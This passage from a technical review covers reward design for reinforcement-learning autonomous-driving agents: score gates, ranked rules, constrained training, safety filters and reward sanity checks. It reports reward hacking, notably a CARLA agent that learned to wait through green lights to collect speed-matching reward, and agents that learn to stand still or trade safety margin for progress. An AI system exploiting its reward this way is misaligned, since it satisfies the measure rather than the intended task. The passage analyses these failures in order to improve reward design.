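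Dividing by the standard deviation can make training discourage a slightly slow plan in one scene as strongly as a crash in another. Suppose seven of eight plans score 0.92 and the eighth scores 0.90 because it is a little slow. The eighth plan's advantage is −2.65. If it instead hits a cyclist and scores 0, its advantage is also −2.65. Within the same scene, a crash still ranks below a slow plan. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that Dagda and colleagues compared, only subtracts the average. The slow plan's advantage is then −0.0175 and the crash's is −0.805, which seems a better fit for a safety reward.

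*DriveStack-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists six models trained this way, with scores from 89.1 to 91.6 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The human drivers had no at-fault collisions, while the six models averaged between 97.9 and 99.4 on the at-fault collision term.

### What the training improved

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares ten families of driving models on the same tests, making it easier to see what reinforcement learning adds. In three comparisons within one family, ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised PDMS on undamaged camera images by 4.14 to 4.84 points. Staying on the drivable area contributed 2.20 to 2.70 of those points and progress 1.65 to 1.77. At-fault collisions contributed between −0.04 and +0.04, so the models became hardly any better at avoiding them.

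The team also scored the same plans with EPDMS, the benchmark's second version. EPDMS adds gates for driving direction and red lights, and weighted terms for lane keeping and *extended comfort* (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). Extended comfort measures whether consecutive plans agree, and the training reward did not include it.

| Model | PDMS before and after | Extended comfort before and after | EPDMS before and after |
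|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.4 → 90.7 | 86.2 → 27.5 | 86.4 → 81.3 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 → 90.5 | 63.7 → 19.7 | 85.8 → 82.0 |
| NoRD | 76.6 → 85.8 | 81.9 → 80.0 | 76.3 → 84.5 |

Extended comfort also fell in a larger ReCogDrive model, to 21.45. PDMS has its own comfort term, but ReCogDrive already had the maximum score on it before reinforcement learning, so training couldn't raise it. A car that keeps changing its plan would probably be unpleasant to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict. NoRD is an exception, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce extended comfort.

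Fu and colleagues suggest the obvious fix, adding extended comfort to the reward, but whatever the new reward omits could then get worse in the same way. Other teams alter the score before training on it. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) trains on PDMS alone at first, then replaces it with rewards for the path's endpoint and for safety. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different score, based on human ratings, which checks a path only at three and five seconds. A model could stray between those times without losing points, so the training version checks every second.

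### Progress when the camera image is poor

Fu and colleagues also trained a model on blurred and darkened images before any reinforcement learning. It scored only 0.38 PDMS points lower on such images than on clean ones. After standard GRPO on clean images, the gap grew to 0.84. Under blur, time to collision added 0.58 points to the gap and at-fault collisions added 0.28, while progress offset 0.29. They attribute this to the policy still pursuing progress at the expense of its safety margin when images are degraded.

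Reinforcement learning still improved the model's PDMS on blurred images, from 86.29 to 89.65. But a driver who can't see well should slow down, and this policy kept its progress while becoming less safe. The reward may have encouraged that, because it gave progress a weight of 10, twice the weight in the evaluation. Lowering the weight to 5 raised the average score over clean and degraded images by 0.27 points on a separate set of scenes, a small gain that is consistent with this explanation.

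The effect of reinforcement learning also varied between model families. It made Qwen-Drive more robust to degraded images and NoRD less robust, although both scored higher on clean images.

### Half a metre between 87 and 0

With a gate, a small change in the plan can cause a large drop in the score. Fu and colleagues had their best model produce six plans for each of 12,146 scenes. In 153 scenes, the scores of the best and worst plans differed by at least 50 points, and in 143 of those the two plans were never more than a metre apart. In one scene, where they were never more than half a metre apart, two of the six plans scored about 87 and the other four scored 0 because they left the drivable area.

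This is sometimes correct, as when half a metre is the difference between passing a cyclist and hitting one. It makes less sense when a wheel barely crosses the edge of the mapped road, which is penalised as heavily as running someone over. Like a collision-only penalty, the gate also does not reward leaving a wider margin.

Random variation between plans reduces this effect during training, because plans aimed close to the edge will sometimes cross it. This incentive to leave a margin shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent.

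The cliff also affects published comparisons. Some teams report the best of several plans, chosen using the correct scores, which a car on the road would not have. For three of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, picking the best of six plans this way added 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83 points separating the top five earlier methods.

### Ranked objectives

Ranking avoids exchange rates altogether. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a system from the self-driving company nuTonomy. A *rule* is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* puts the rules in order of priority. If the order is complete, outcome x beats outcome y when

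$$r_k(x) < r_k(y)$$

at the highest-priority rule k on which they differ. This is called a *lexicographic* order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter that differs. No saving in time can make up for a worse result on a rule higher up. Rulebooks may also leave some rules unranked against each other, such as lane keeping and clearance from obstacles, so that developers can settle the matter later.

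A strict ranking of rules suits a planner that compares a few predicted paths. Most of the paths hit nothing, so they tie at zero on the collision rule and the planner chooses between them using the lower-ranked rules. A reinforcement learning agent instead estimates average returns, which almost never tie exactly. If driving carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per hour and staying parked carries a one-in-ten-million chance, an agent that follows the strict ranking stays parked, because progress counts only when options tie on safety.

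The agent will only drive if the ranking includes a level of risk that counts as safe enough. If p(π) is the crash risk of policy π and δ is the tolerated risk, the first comparison can use

$$\max\big(0,\; p(\pi) - \delta\big)$$

If the tolerated crash risk δ is one in 100,000 per hour, driving and parking both score zero on safety, so the choice between them depends on progress. A reckless policy with a risk of one in 1,000 still loses on safety. The designer no longer has to choose weights but does have to choose δ, which is much the same number as the acceptance criterion that ISO 21448 leaves to the developer. The same number could also be the limit in constrained training. The 2024 review counts the manual tuning of such thresholds as a drawback, but people outside the design team can at least understand and debate a tolerated crash risk.

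### An agent trained on a ranking

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) builds a ranking of objectives into the learning algorithm. Safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road) comes first, then risk (closeness to other road users), followed by lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent's network has a separate output for each objective and predicts the distribution of returns for every possible action, not only the average.

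The algorithm compares actions on safety first. It builds an ideal profile from the best value that any action achieves at each point of the spread, then measures each action's average distance from that profile. One action beats another if it is closer to the ideal by more than a tolerance ε. Otherwise, the algorithm treats the two as equally safe and compares them on the next objective, so a lower-priority objective can't overturn a decision based on a higher-priority one.

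Take three actions with invented safety returns at the bad, middle and good end of the spread:

| Action | Bad | Middle | Good | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Accelerate | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

With ε at 0.2, accelerating is ruled out, and braking and holding speed count as equal. If those two also tie on risk and lane keeping, the agent holds speed because that makes more progress. With ε at 0, only braking remains. If several actions are left after the last objective, the agent picks one at random. During training, when it estimates future returns, it also ignores actions that a higher-priority objective has ruled out.

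The team tested this in CARLA at three junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. Two baselines used a weighted sum of the same objectives, and one had extra outputs to match the size of the new network.

| Traffic density | Method | Collision | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Weighted sum | 24.8% | 1.3% | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | Weighted sum, larger network | 27.2% | 2.3% | 70.4% |
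| 0.5 | Ranking | 17.5% | 1.0% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | Weighted sum | 47.2% | 1.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.75 | Weighted sum, larger network | 45.1% | 1.6% | 53.2% |
| 0.75 | Ranking | 31.4% | 0.5% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | Weighted sum | 53.8% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| 1.0 | Weighted sum, larger network | 48.5% | 1.5% | 49.8% |
| 1.0 | Ranking | 35.3% | 0.7% | 63.7% |

Unlike the risk penalty in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the ranking reduced collisions without causing more cars to leave the road. Results also varied much less between training runs than with the weighted sum. A fourth method, which had separate outputs but averaged them to choose an action, led to more crashes than either baseline. The benefit therefore seems to come from the ranking rather than from splitting up the reward.

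At the highest density, tightening the tolerance ε from 0.4 to 0.2 lowered the collision rate from 51.2% to 35.3%. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that an agent with no tolerance might stay still for a negligible gain in clearance, but they tested no value below 0.2. This problem may have appeared in a version that used the ranking to choose actions but not in training. That version had the fewest collisions, but about 3 to 5% of its drives ended without a success, a collision or a departure from the road, presumably because time ran out.

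However, the agent uses ε to compare actions with each other, whereas the threshold δ defines what is safe enough. If every available action is dangerous, the agent can therefore treat two of them as equally safe and pick the faster one. The algorithm also rescales its estimates before comparing them, so an ε of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular chance of a crash. Collisions occurred in more than a third of drives, which shows that the risk can be far from acceptable even when the priorities are in the correct order.

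### When a traffic rule conflicts with avoiding harm

Traffic rules usually protect people, but the 2024 review keeps them separate from safety because the law can change with the situation. Following a rule can sometimes be more dangerous than breaking it. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car is travelling too fast to stop for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that a human driver who crossed the line might plead *necessity*, a legal defence for breaking a rule to prevent greater harm.

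Gates work badly when avoiding a crash requires breaking a traffic rule. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that EPDMS halves the score for driving 2 to 6 metres the wrong way and reduces it to zero beyond 6 metres. If avoiding an obstacle takes 10 metres on the wrong side of the road, the swerve and the crash both score zero, so the agent gains nothing by swerving.

*PlanWAM* (2026) describes a filter that the benchmark uses as a partial remedy. If the human driver in the recording also scored zero on a term, the agent gets full marks for that term. The agent can then drive around a broken-down truck as the human did without penalty. But the filter applies whether or not the human had a good reason, so if the driver carelessly ran a red light, the agent can run it too without penalty. The filter also requires a recording of a human in the same situation, which a simulator that generates its own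 traffic doesn't have.

A ranking handles the double line more naturally by placing the collision rule above the rule about the line. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a planner chooses which rule to break. When a stationary car is too close for the planner to stop behind it, the planner breaks a lane rule and swerves. In a second scenario, another vehicle blocks the next lane, so the planner breaks a lower-ranked speed rule and halts.

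Censi and colleagues also recommend measuring how badly a car breaks a rule. For a 45 km/h limit, they multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. A car that has to speed up to escape danger can then limit its penalty by slowing down afterwards, whereas a yes-or-no rule gives the same penalty for one second over the limit as for an hour.

For a learning agent, ranking traffic rules below safety brings back the problem of ties. If every difference in crash risk counts, however small, the rules only matter when two actions are exactly equally safe. For example, stopping at a red light slightly raises the chance of being hit from behind, so the agent could run the light whenever the junction looked empty. The safe-enough threshold is needed here too, so that the agent breaks a rule only to avoid a serious danger, not for a tiny gain in safety.

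The order of the top rules can also have troubling results. In another example from Censi and colleagues, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. That is reasonable if the object is a fallen box, but if it is a person and swerving would only scrape the oncoming car, the same ranking protects the company from liability while letting the car hit the pedestrian. Ranking their rule on kinetic energy transferred to human bodies above fault would prevent this. PDMS has a similar weakness, since its collision term ignores crashes that are not the agent's fault.

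Including a rule also doesn't guarantee that it affects the planner. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for its planner, but two of them, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that never register a violation.

Priorities may also need to vary. *ScenicRules* (2026) lets an ambulance on duty put progress above some road rules, so it can drive against the traffic. *ScenicRules* can also swap the priorities of groups of rules until the ranking agrees better with people's judgements of example drives. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set the priorities after public discussion. This seems a better way to choose the highest priorities, because people judging example drives may well prefer a car that speeds a little.

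## Setting safety as a limit outside the reward

Weighted sums, gates and rankings all keep safety inside the objective that the agent maximises. A designer can instead reward only progress and comfort, and set safety as a limit that the policy must not exceed, however much reward it could earn by doing so. The limit can apply to the policy's average behaviour, as in constrained training, or to each action, with a filter that blocks unsafe ones.

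### Maximising reward within a budget

Constrained training keeps two scores. Besides the reward, every step has a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the average return, $J_c$ the average cost per episode, and d the *budget*. If a collision ends the episode, $J_c$ is the probability of a collision per episode.

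According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common way to solve this is the Lagrangian approach, which merges the two scores into one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \quad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a fixed λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, this is ordinary training with a penalty of λ points per collision. But the algorithm doesn't keep λ fixed. After each round of training it measures the cost $\hat J_c$ in recent episodes and sets

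$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same rule to limit a vehicle's power consumption, also puts a ceiling on λ.

In the SOTIF example of a fast policy and a cautious one, the designer had to guess the accident penalty. The limit was one accident per million km, and the cautious policy, with 0.5 accidents, scored higher than the fast one, with 2, only if the penalty was more than about 67 points per accident. The multiplier λ replaces that guess with a penalty that is adjusted during training. If λ starts at 50, η is 10 and accidents are counted per million km, the fast policy scores higher when λ is 50 and again when it is 60. It exceeds the limit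 by 1 each time, so λ rises to 70. The cautious policy then scores higher, but it is 0.5 under the limit, so λ falls to 65 and the fast policy scores higher again.

From then on, λ cycles between 65 and 75, and training selects the fast policy a third of the time. The average over the cycle is exactly one accident per million km, although neither policy has that rate. Real training can select from many policies between these two, so the swings may be smaller. Engineers still have to check the network they put in the car, because its accident rate may be far from the average over training.

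The algorithm can also exceed its budget. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one Lagrangian method ended a simulated task with an average cost of 42.5 on a budget of 15 and 43.8 on a budget of 25, and it also exceeded a budget of 35. Two of the three settings had only one training run, so these results are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### A budget for collisions

The budget is where an acceptance criterion in the style of SOTIF fits most directly. If the criterion is one collision per 500,000 km and an episode covers 10 km, then

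$$d = \frac{10}{500{,}000} = 0.00002$$

When safety is a limit outside the reward, the designer doesn't have to convert collisions into reward points. The designer can also set several limits, including a separate one for pedestrians, each with its own multiplier.

A budget that represents an accident rate needs an undiscounted cost, but many versions of constrained training discount the cost in the same way as the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a collision one minute into the drive adds only 0.0024 to the cost, so a policy could crash on nearly every trip after the first few minutes and stay within budget.

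The bigger difficulty is that collisions at this rate are too rare to learn from. A policy exactly at the limit averages 0.2 collisions per batch of 10,000 training episodes. About 82% of its batches contain no collisions, and even a policy with ten times the allowed collision rate has none in about one batch in seven. When a batch has no collisions, the measured cost is zero, λ falls slightly, and the algorithm gets no information about which behaviour is riskier. When a batch has one collision, the measured cost is 0.0001, five times the limit, and λ jumps.

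Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2016 that an algorithm needs about 1/p drives on average to encounter one accident that has probability p per drive. Here that is 50,000 drives. With constrained training, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but the training data still contains too few crashes.

### Getting a usable signal

One remedy is to count a more common event, such as a near miss or a violation of the RSS distance. If there were 1,000 near misses for every collision, the budget would become 0.02 near misses per episode, and 10,000 episodes at the limit would contain about 200.

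In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a cost for constrained training that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap to another vehicle or the road edge shrinks from 3 metres to 1. A collision or leaving the road adds 5. The agent gets a signal on many more drives than it would if the cost counted only accidents, but the budget of 0.2 then combines closeness with crashes and can't be read as an accident rate.

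The ratio of near misses to collisions can also change. In their RSS paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that "almost an accident" predicts accidents in the difficult, rare cases. Training makes near misses a worse predictor, because the agent learns to avoid whatever the designer counts, so engineers need to measure the ratio again after training, using collision data.

*Importance sampling* keeps the real event but makes it more common in the simulator. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each drive's cost by the scenario's share of real driving divided by its share of training, as in the discussion of exposure.

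Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one real drive in 10,000, and the policy hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. This scenario alone uses up half the budget, but 10,000 ordinary episodes would contain only 0.1 of these collisions on average. If the simulator includes the scenario in every tenth episode, 10,000 episodes contain about 100 collisions. Weighting each collision by 0.001 gives the correct rate of 0.00001 per drive with far less noise. But if the assumed frequency of the scenario is ten times too low, the estimated collision rate will be too.

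A designer who doesn't trust the frequencies can leave out the correction and give each hard scenario its own limit, such as hitting the pedestrian in at most 1% of cases. If the scenario occurs in one drive in 10,000, that limit would use 5% of the overall budget. Setting the limit still requires a rough estimate of the frequency, but an error in that estimate doesn't distort every training step. However, an agent that meets a hidden pedestrian on every tenth training drive may learn to crawl past every parked van, unless the reward for progress in those scenarios reflects how rare they are.

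### Averages and worst cases

A policy can meet the budget with a one-in-50,000 chance of a collision on every drive. A policy that crashes on one in ten drives along a single awkward route, and never crashes elsewhere, also meets it if that route makes up one drive in 5,000, because the average collision rate is the same.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on expected cost "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures". *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism and adds a short-term constraint to the long-term one.

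*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a way to train for bad outcomes specifically. It is the average of the worst fraction β of returns:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = E\big[Z \mid Z \le \text{VaR}_\beta(Z)\big]$$

Here Z is the return, which varies from drive to drive, and $\text{VaR}_\beta$ is the value that separates the worst fraction β of returns from the rest. For example, suppose two policies each complete 100 drives. The steady one returns 8 points every time. The risky one returns 10 points on 95 drives and −20 on the other five, so it averages 8.5 and ordinary training would select it. With β at 10%, only the worst ten drives count. For the risky policy, these are the five bad drives and five ordinary ones, which average (5 × −20 + 5 × 10)/10 = −5. The steady policy still averages 8, so it now ranks well above the risky one.

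CVaR helps much less when crashes are very rare. Li and colleagues use a β of 0.25. If one drive in 50,000 ends in a crash, the worst quarter contains that crash and about 12,500 drives that were merely slow or jerky. The crash counts four times (1/β) as much as it would in an ordinary average, which is a modest change when the penalty might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Estimating CVaR with a β small enough to single out the crashes would take as many drives as estimating the accident rate itself. Li and colleagues also found that a very low β made their agent treat normal situations as dangerous and stop moving.

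### Filtering unsafe actions

A filter works on single actions instead of averages. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, describe a system with two controllers. The main controller, which can be a neural network, drives whenever possible. When the gap to the car in front is about to fall below the RSS safe distance, a decision module switches to a much simpler controller that brakes. The module switches back once the gap is comfortably safe. In the earlier example with both cars at 20 m/s, the main controller would keep driving until the gap shrank to about 56.5 metres.

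Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a simple rule for a train that must stop before a fixed point. The train may accelerate only if it would still have room to brake afterwards. With speed v, acceleration A, braking B and T seconds between decisions, the distance left must be at least

$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}$$

At 20 m/s, with A and B both 1 m/s² and a decision every second, the required distance is 241 metres. If less track remains, the filter brakes the train regardless of the policy's output. Feng and colleagues note that a learned controller could then optimise speed, energy use and comfort, with no safety term in its objective.

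Other filters change the action as little as possible. The one in Li and colleagues' experiment computes a safety margin for each nearby vehicle and, roughly speaking, prevents any margin from shrinking by more than a set fraction per step. Among the actions that meet this limit, it picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the highest safe acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

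Li and colleagues tested this in simulation at junctions without traffic lights. Their full system trains on CVaR and has an adaptive filter. The filter loosens when five networks give similar, confident estimates of the return and tightens when they don't. They counted a crash or a broken traffic rule as a violation.

| Method | Success | Violation | Stuck | Violation in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
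| Ordinary training | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% |
| Constrained training | 74.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| CVaR, no filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.4% |
| CVaR and adaptive filter | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

Constrained training removed about two fifths of the violations, but so many more cars got stuck that the success rate didn't improve. The fixed filter was as safe as the full system in normal traffic but nearly useless, because the car hardly moved. In dense traffic, the adaptive filter allowed more than twice as many violations as the fixed one, but it got 86.3% of cars through instead of 8.5%.

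The averages come from three training runs per method, and the results for ordinary training varied a lot between runs. The reward still deducted 50 points for a collision and penalised closeness, so the experiment doesn't test a reward without safety terms.

Even with the fixed filter, nearly one drive in twenty ended in a violation. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, and sometimes no action within the car's physical limits satisfies the rule. Loosening the filter when the networks agree is also risky, because they can all agree and still be wrong about a situation that was not in their training data.

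Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, handle cases where no action is safe by allowing *slack*, which means the planner can break a distance rule but is penalized for it. Their system completed all 100 one-minute highway drives in light traffic, 98 in medium traffic and 84 in heavy traffic. In a separate test on a four-lane road, reducing the slack lowered the success rate from 97.5% to 90%, so slack seems useful. But it turns the distance rule back into a weighted penalty, and the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title are weaker than they sound.

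### What the agent learns behind a filter

A filter changes the outcomes the agent learns from. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate towards a stationary car and the filter brakes instead, so the car doesn't crash. If the training algorithm records the proposed action, the agent learns that accelerating towards stationary cars is harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises that the network estimating returns should learn from the action the car carried out. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) record the corrected action. They also phase in their filter during training so that the agent doesn't settle early on timid driving.

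Recording the right action isn't enough to make the agent careful. A reliable filter prevents every crash, so the agent never has to learn how to avoid one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because the agent can concentrate on its task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), however, an agent learning to control a drifting car needed fewer corrections as training went on. An agent rewarded only for progress has less reason to avoid corrections. If it loses no time by letting the filter brake, it may repeatedly drive up to the limit, which is unpleasant for passengers and leaves only the filter to prevent a crash.

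Oh and colleagues prove that relying on a filter need not reduce performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could make a failure unavoidable and no others. If the agent trains with this filter and keeps it afterwards, the best policy it can learn earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe without a filter. In their tests with a small simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely allowed no violations in five training runs, while one that relied on a learned estimate of danger allowed some. The obstacles in those tests didn't move, so a stopped car was always safe, which isn't true on a motorway.

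The proof also requires the same filter in training and on the road. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that adding the filter only after training will make the agent act suboptimally, because its surroundings no longer respond as it learned. Removing the filter after training is more dangerous. A designer can measure how much the agent depends on the filter by switching it off in simulation and counting the crashes. Li and colleagues' version without a filter doesn't measure this dependence, because they trained it without one from the start. A small penalty for each intervention would also encourage the agent to stay away from the limit.

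### Does the reward need to define safety?

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that hard safety constraints belong outside the learning system. In their design, the learned part chooses what they call desires, such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which vehicles to let through. A planner that doesn't learn then looks for the path that best fits these desires without leaving the road or coming too close to another vehicle's predicted path. A badly designed reward could make the car drive too hesitantly or aggressively, but the planner would still reject a path that it predicts will end in a crash. They tried the design on a difficult merge using proprietary software, and present the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

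A strength of this position is that a proof doesn't require 50,000 drives to find one crash. Eberhart and colleagues add that a proof lists every assumption, so outsiders can check them, and that it holds even if the main controller is a black box. Engineers could therefore change the reward and retrain the policy without redoing the proof, which accident statistics don't allow. On this view, the reward is a training tool and shouldn't be used to define safety.

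A filter covers only the hazards its rules describe. Eberhart and colleagues point out that engineers have to derive RSS rules separately for each driving scenario. Their rule for pulling over and stopping at a chosen place assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one changes speed, the car falls back on the basic distance rule and stops trying to reach that place. No distance rule would stop a car from blocking a fire engine or from pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

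The rules also depend on how accurately they model the world. Feng and colleagues note that a cautious model makes the filter overly cautious, and their own version loosens its limits as it measures how well the train really brakes. An optimistic model is worse, because the safety proof then applies to a car that brakes better than the real one. The filter is also not independent of the policy if both use the same cameras and perception software, because a pedestrian the software misses will be missing from the input to both.

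The reward therefore still matters behind a filter. In the earlier example, overestimating the speed of the car in front by 2 m/s made the calculated safe distance about 5 metres too short. A policy with no safety term in its reward gains no reward for leaving more room than the filter requires, so this error leaves it about 5 metres too close. A policy that normally leaves 10 metres extra is still safe. The filter is the better tool for hazards that engineers can specify in advance, such as running into the car in front, but a collision penalty can also cover crashes that nobody foresaw.

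## Checking the reward and the trained policy

A designer can find many faults in a reward function by examining it before training. Other faults appear only once a policy has learned to exploit them, and measuring how often a policy crashes takes a lot of driving.

### Checking the reward on paper

Besides unsafe shaping and the indifference point, the eight sanity checks of Knox and colleagues cover preference order, loopholes, missing terms, redundant terms, trial-and-error tuning and incomplete descriptions. A wrong preference order or a loophole is a definite fault. Failing one of the later checks is a warning that calls for a closer look.

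To check the preference order, the designer picks two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. The reward passes if

$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

where ≺ means "is worse than". Knox and colleagues compared a parked car with a crash halfway, but other pairs are just as easy to try. Besides its penalties of 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for a pedestrian, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* deducts 15 for leaving the road. On these terms alone, steering onto an empty verge to avoid a car scores 5 points worse than hitting it, and doing the same to avoid a pedestrian gains nothing.

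The check can also expose a poor measure of progress. Suppose the reward is the share of the route covered. One taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both average 0.5, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a number. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the reward ranks the same pairs by average return. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, the score is

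$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

In their driving example, a successful drive returns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above parking. Someone who would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash agrees with the reward on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67. The score is fairly high even though the one disagreement is about how much crashing to tolerate, because every pair counts equally. A designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score raised their success rate at picking a reward that trains a good policy by 41%, though the task was a simple test problem, not driving.

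A *loophole* is a flaw in the reward that allows reward hacking. To confirm one, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of a bad drive with that of the same drive without the bad behaviour. A designer can invent some bad drives in advance, such as circling to collect progress points repeatedly, but others are hard to foresee. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular driving agent for CARLA, whose reward includes points for matching a desired speed. At a red light that speed is zero, so a waiting car earns full points. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many later unlearned this, but the finished policies still approached green lights slowly. The reward formula looks harmless by itself because the loophole depends on the timing of the lights.

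A list of everyone the drive affects makes it easier to find terms missing from the reward. A reward for progress with no term for the passengers' experience may produce violent acceleration. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine papers that leave comfort out of the reward.

A reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs has redundant terms, because both count damage to the car. Knox and colleagues would split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs, then drop the duplicate. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a less obvious redundancy, because it rewards both the distance covered in each step and the speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. Distance per step is speed multiplied by time, so each term's total over a whole route is proportional to the route's length, however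 fast the car goes. If steps last 0.1 seconds and the two weights are equal, a metre of progress earns 45% more than the distance term alone suggests. A designer who compared the collision penalty with the distance term alone would therefore overestimate the agent's caution.

### Trial and error, then and now

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until the result was satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, simulator and training time that the team used.

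Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent with Roach's reward and got a CARLA driving score of 34 when each update used 256 samples. With 1,024 samples, the score fell to 2 because on many routes the agent learned to stand still, which earned it good rewards for position and heading. Their own reward is mainly for completing the route, and the agent trained with it improved from 21 to 38 with the same change. Tuning Roach's reward at the smaller setting would not have revealed the problem.

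Knox and colleagues accept tuning when a designer adjusts shaping that is separate from the true reward, or corrects the true reward after an agent's behaviour shows that the reward measures an outcome badly. Extending the Tartu stop line across both lanes would be a correction to the true reward.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examined ten papers closely and found that only one, on CIRL, fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. The missing details had to come from the other papers' authors, one of whom did not know how long a step lasted in simulated seconds. These details affect which risks the agent takes. The 2019 roundabout agent collected rewards every 0.1 seconds but applied its discount only every 0.4 seconds, so a reader who assumed 0.1 for both would greatly underestimate how much a distant crash counted.

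Some later papers document their rewards much better. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tabulates its reward terms and the ranges from which it draws their weights. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) gives its reward weights in an appendix: 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort. The standard PDM Score uses 5, 5 and 2, so a reader can see that training favoured progress over safety margin. These are individual papers and not a new survey, but they allow outsiders to run the checks.

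The preference order has improved less. *CaRL* gives 100 points for a full route and deducts 1 for a collision, which also ends the run. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores 49 points, more than a parked car, which scores none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the agent would not learn to stay parked early in training. The agent drove far better than Roach, but they did not follow Knox and colleagues' recommendation to raise the penalty later.

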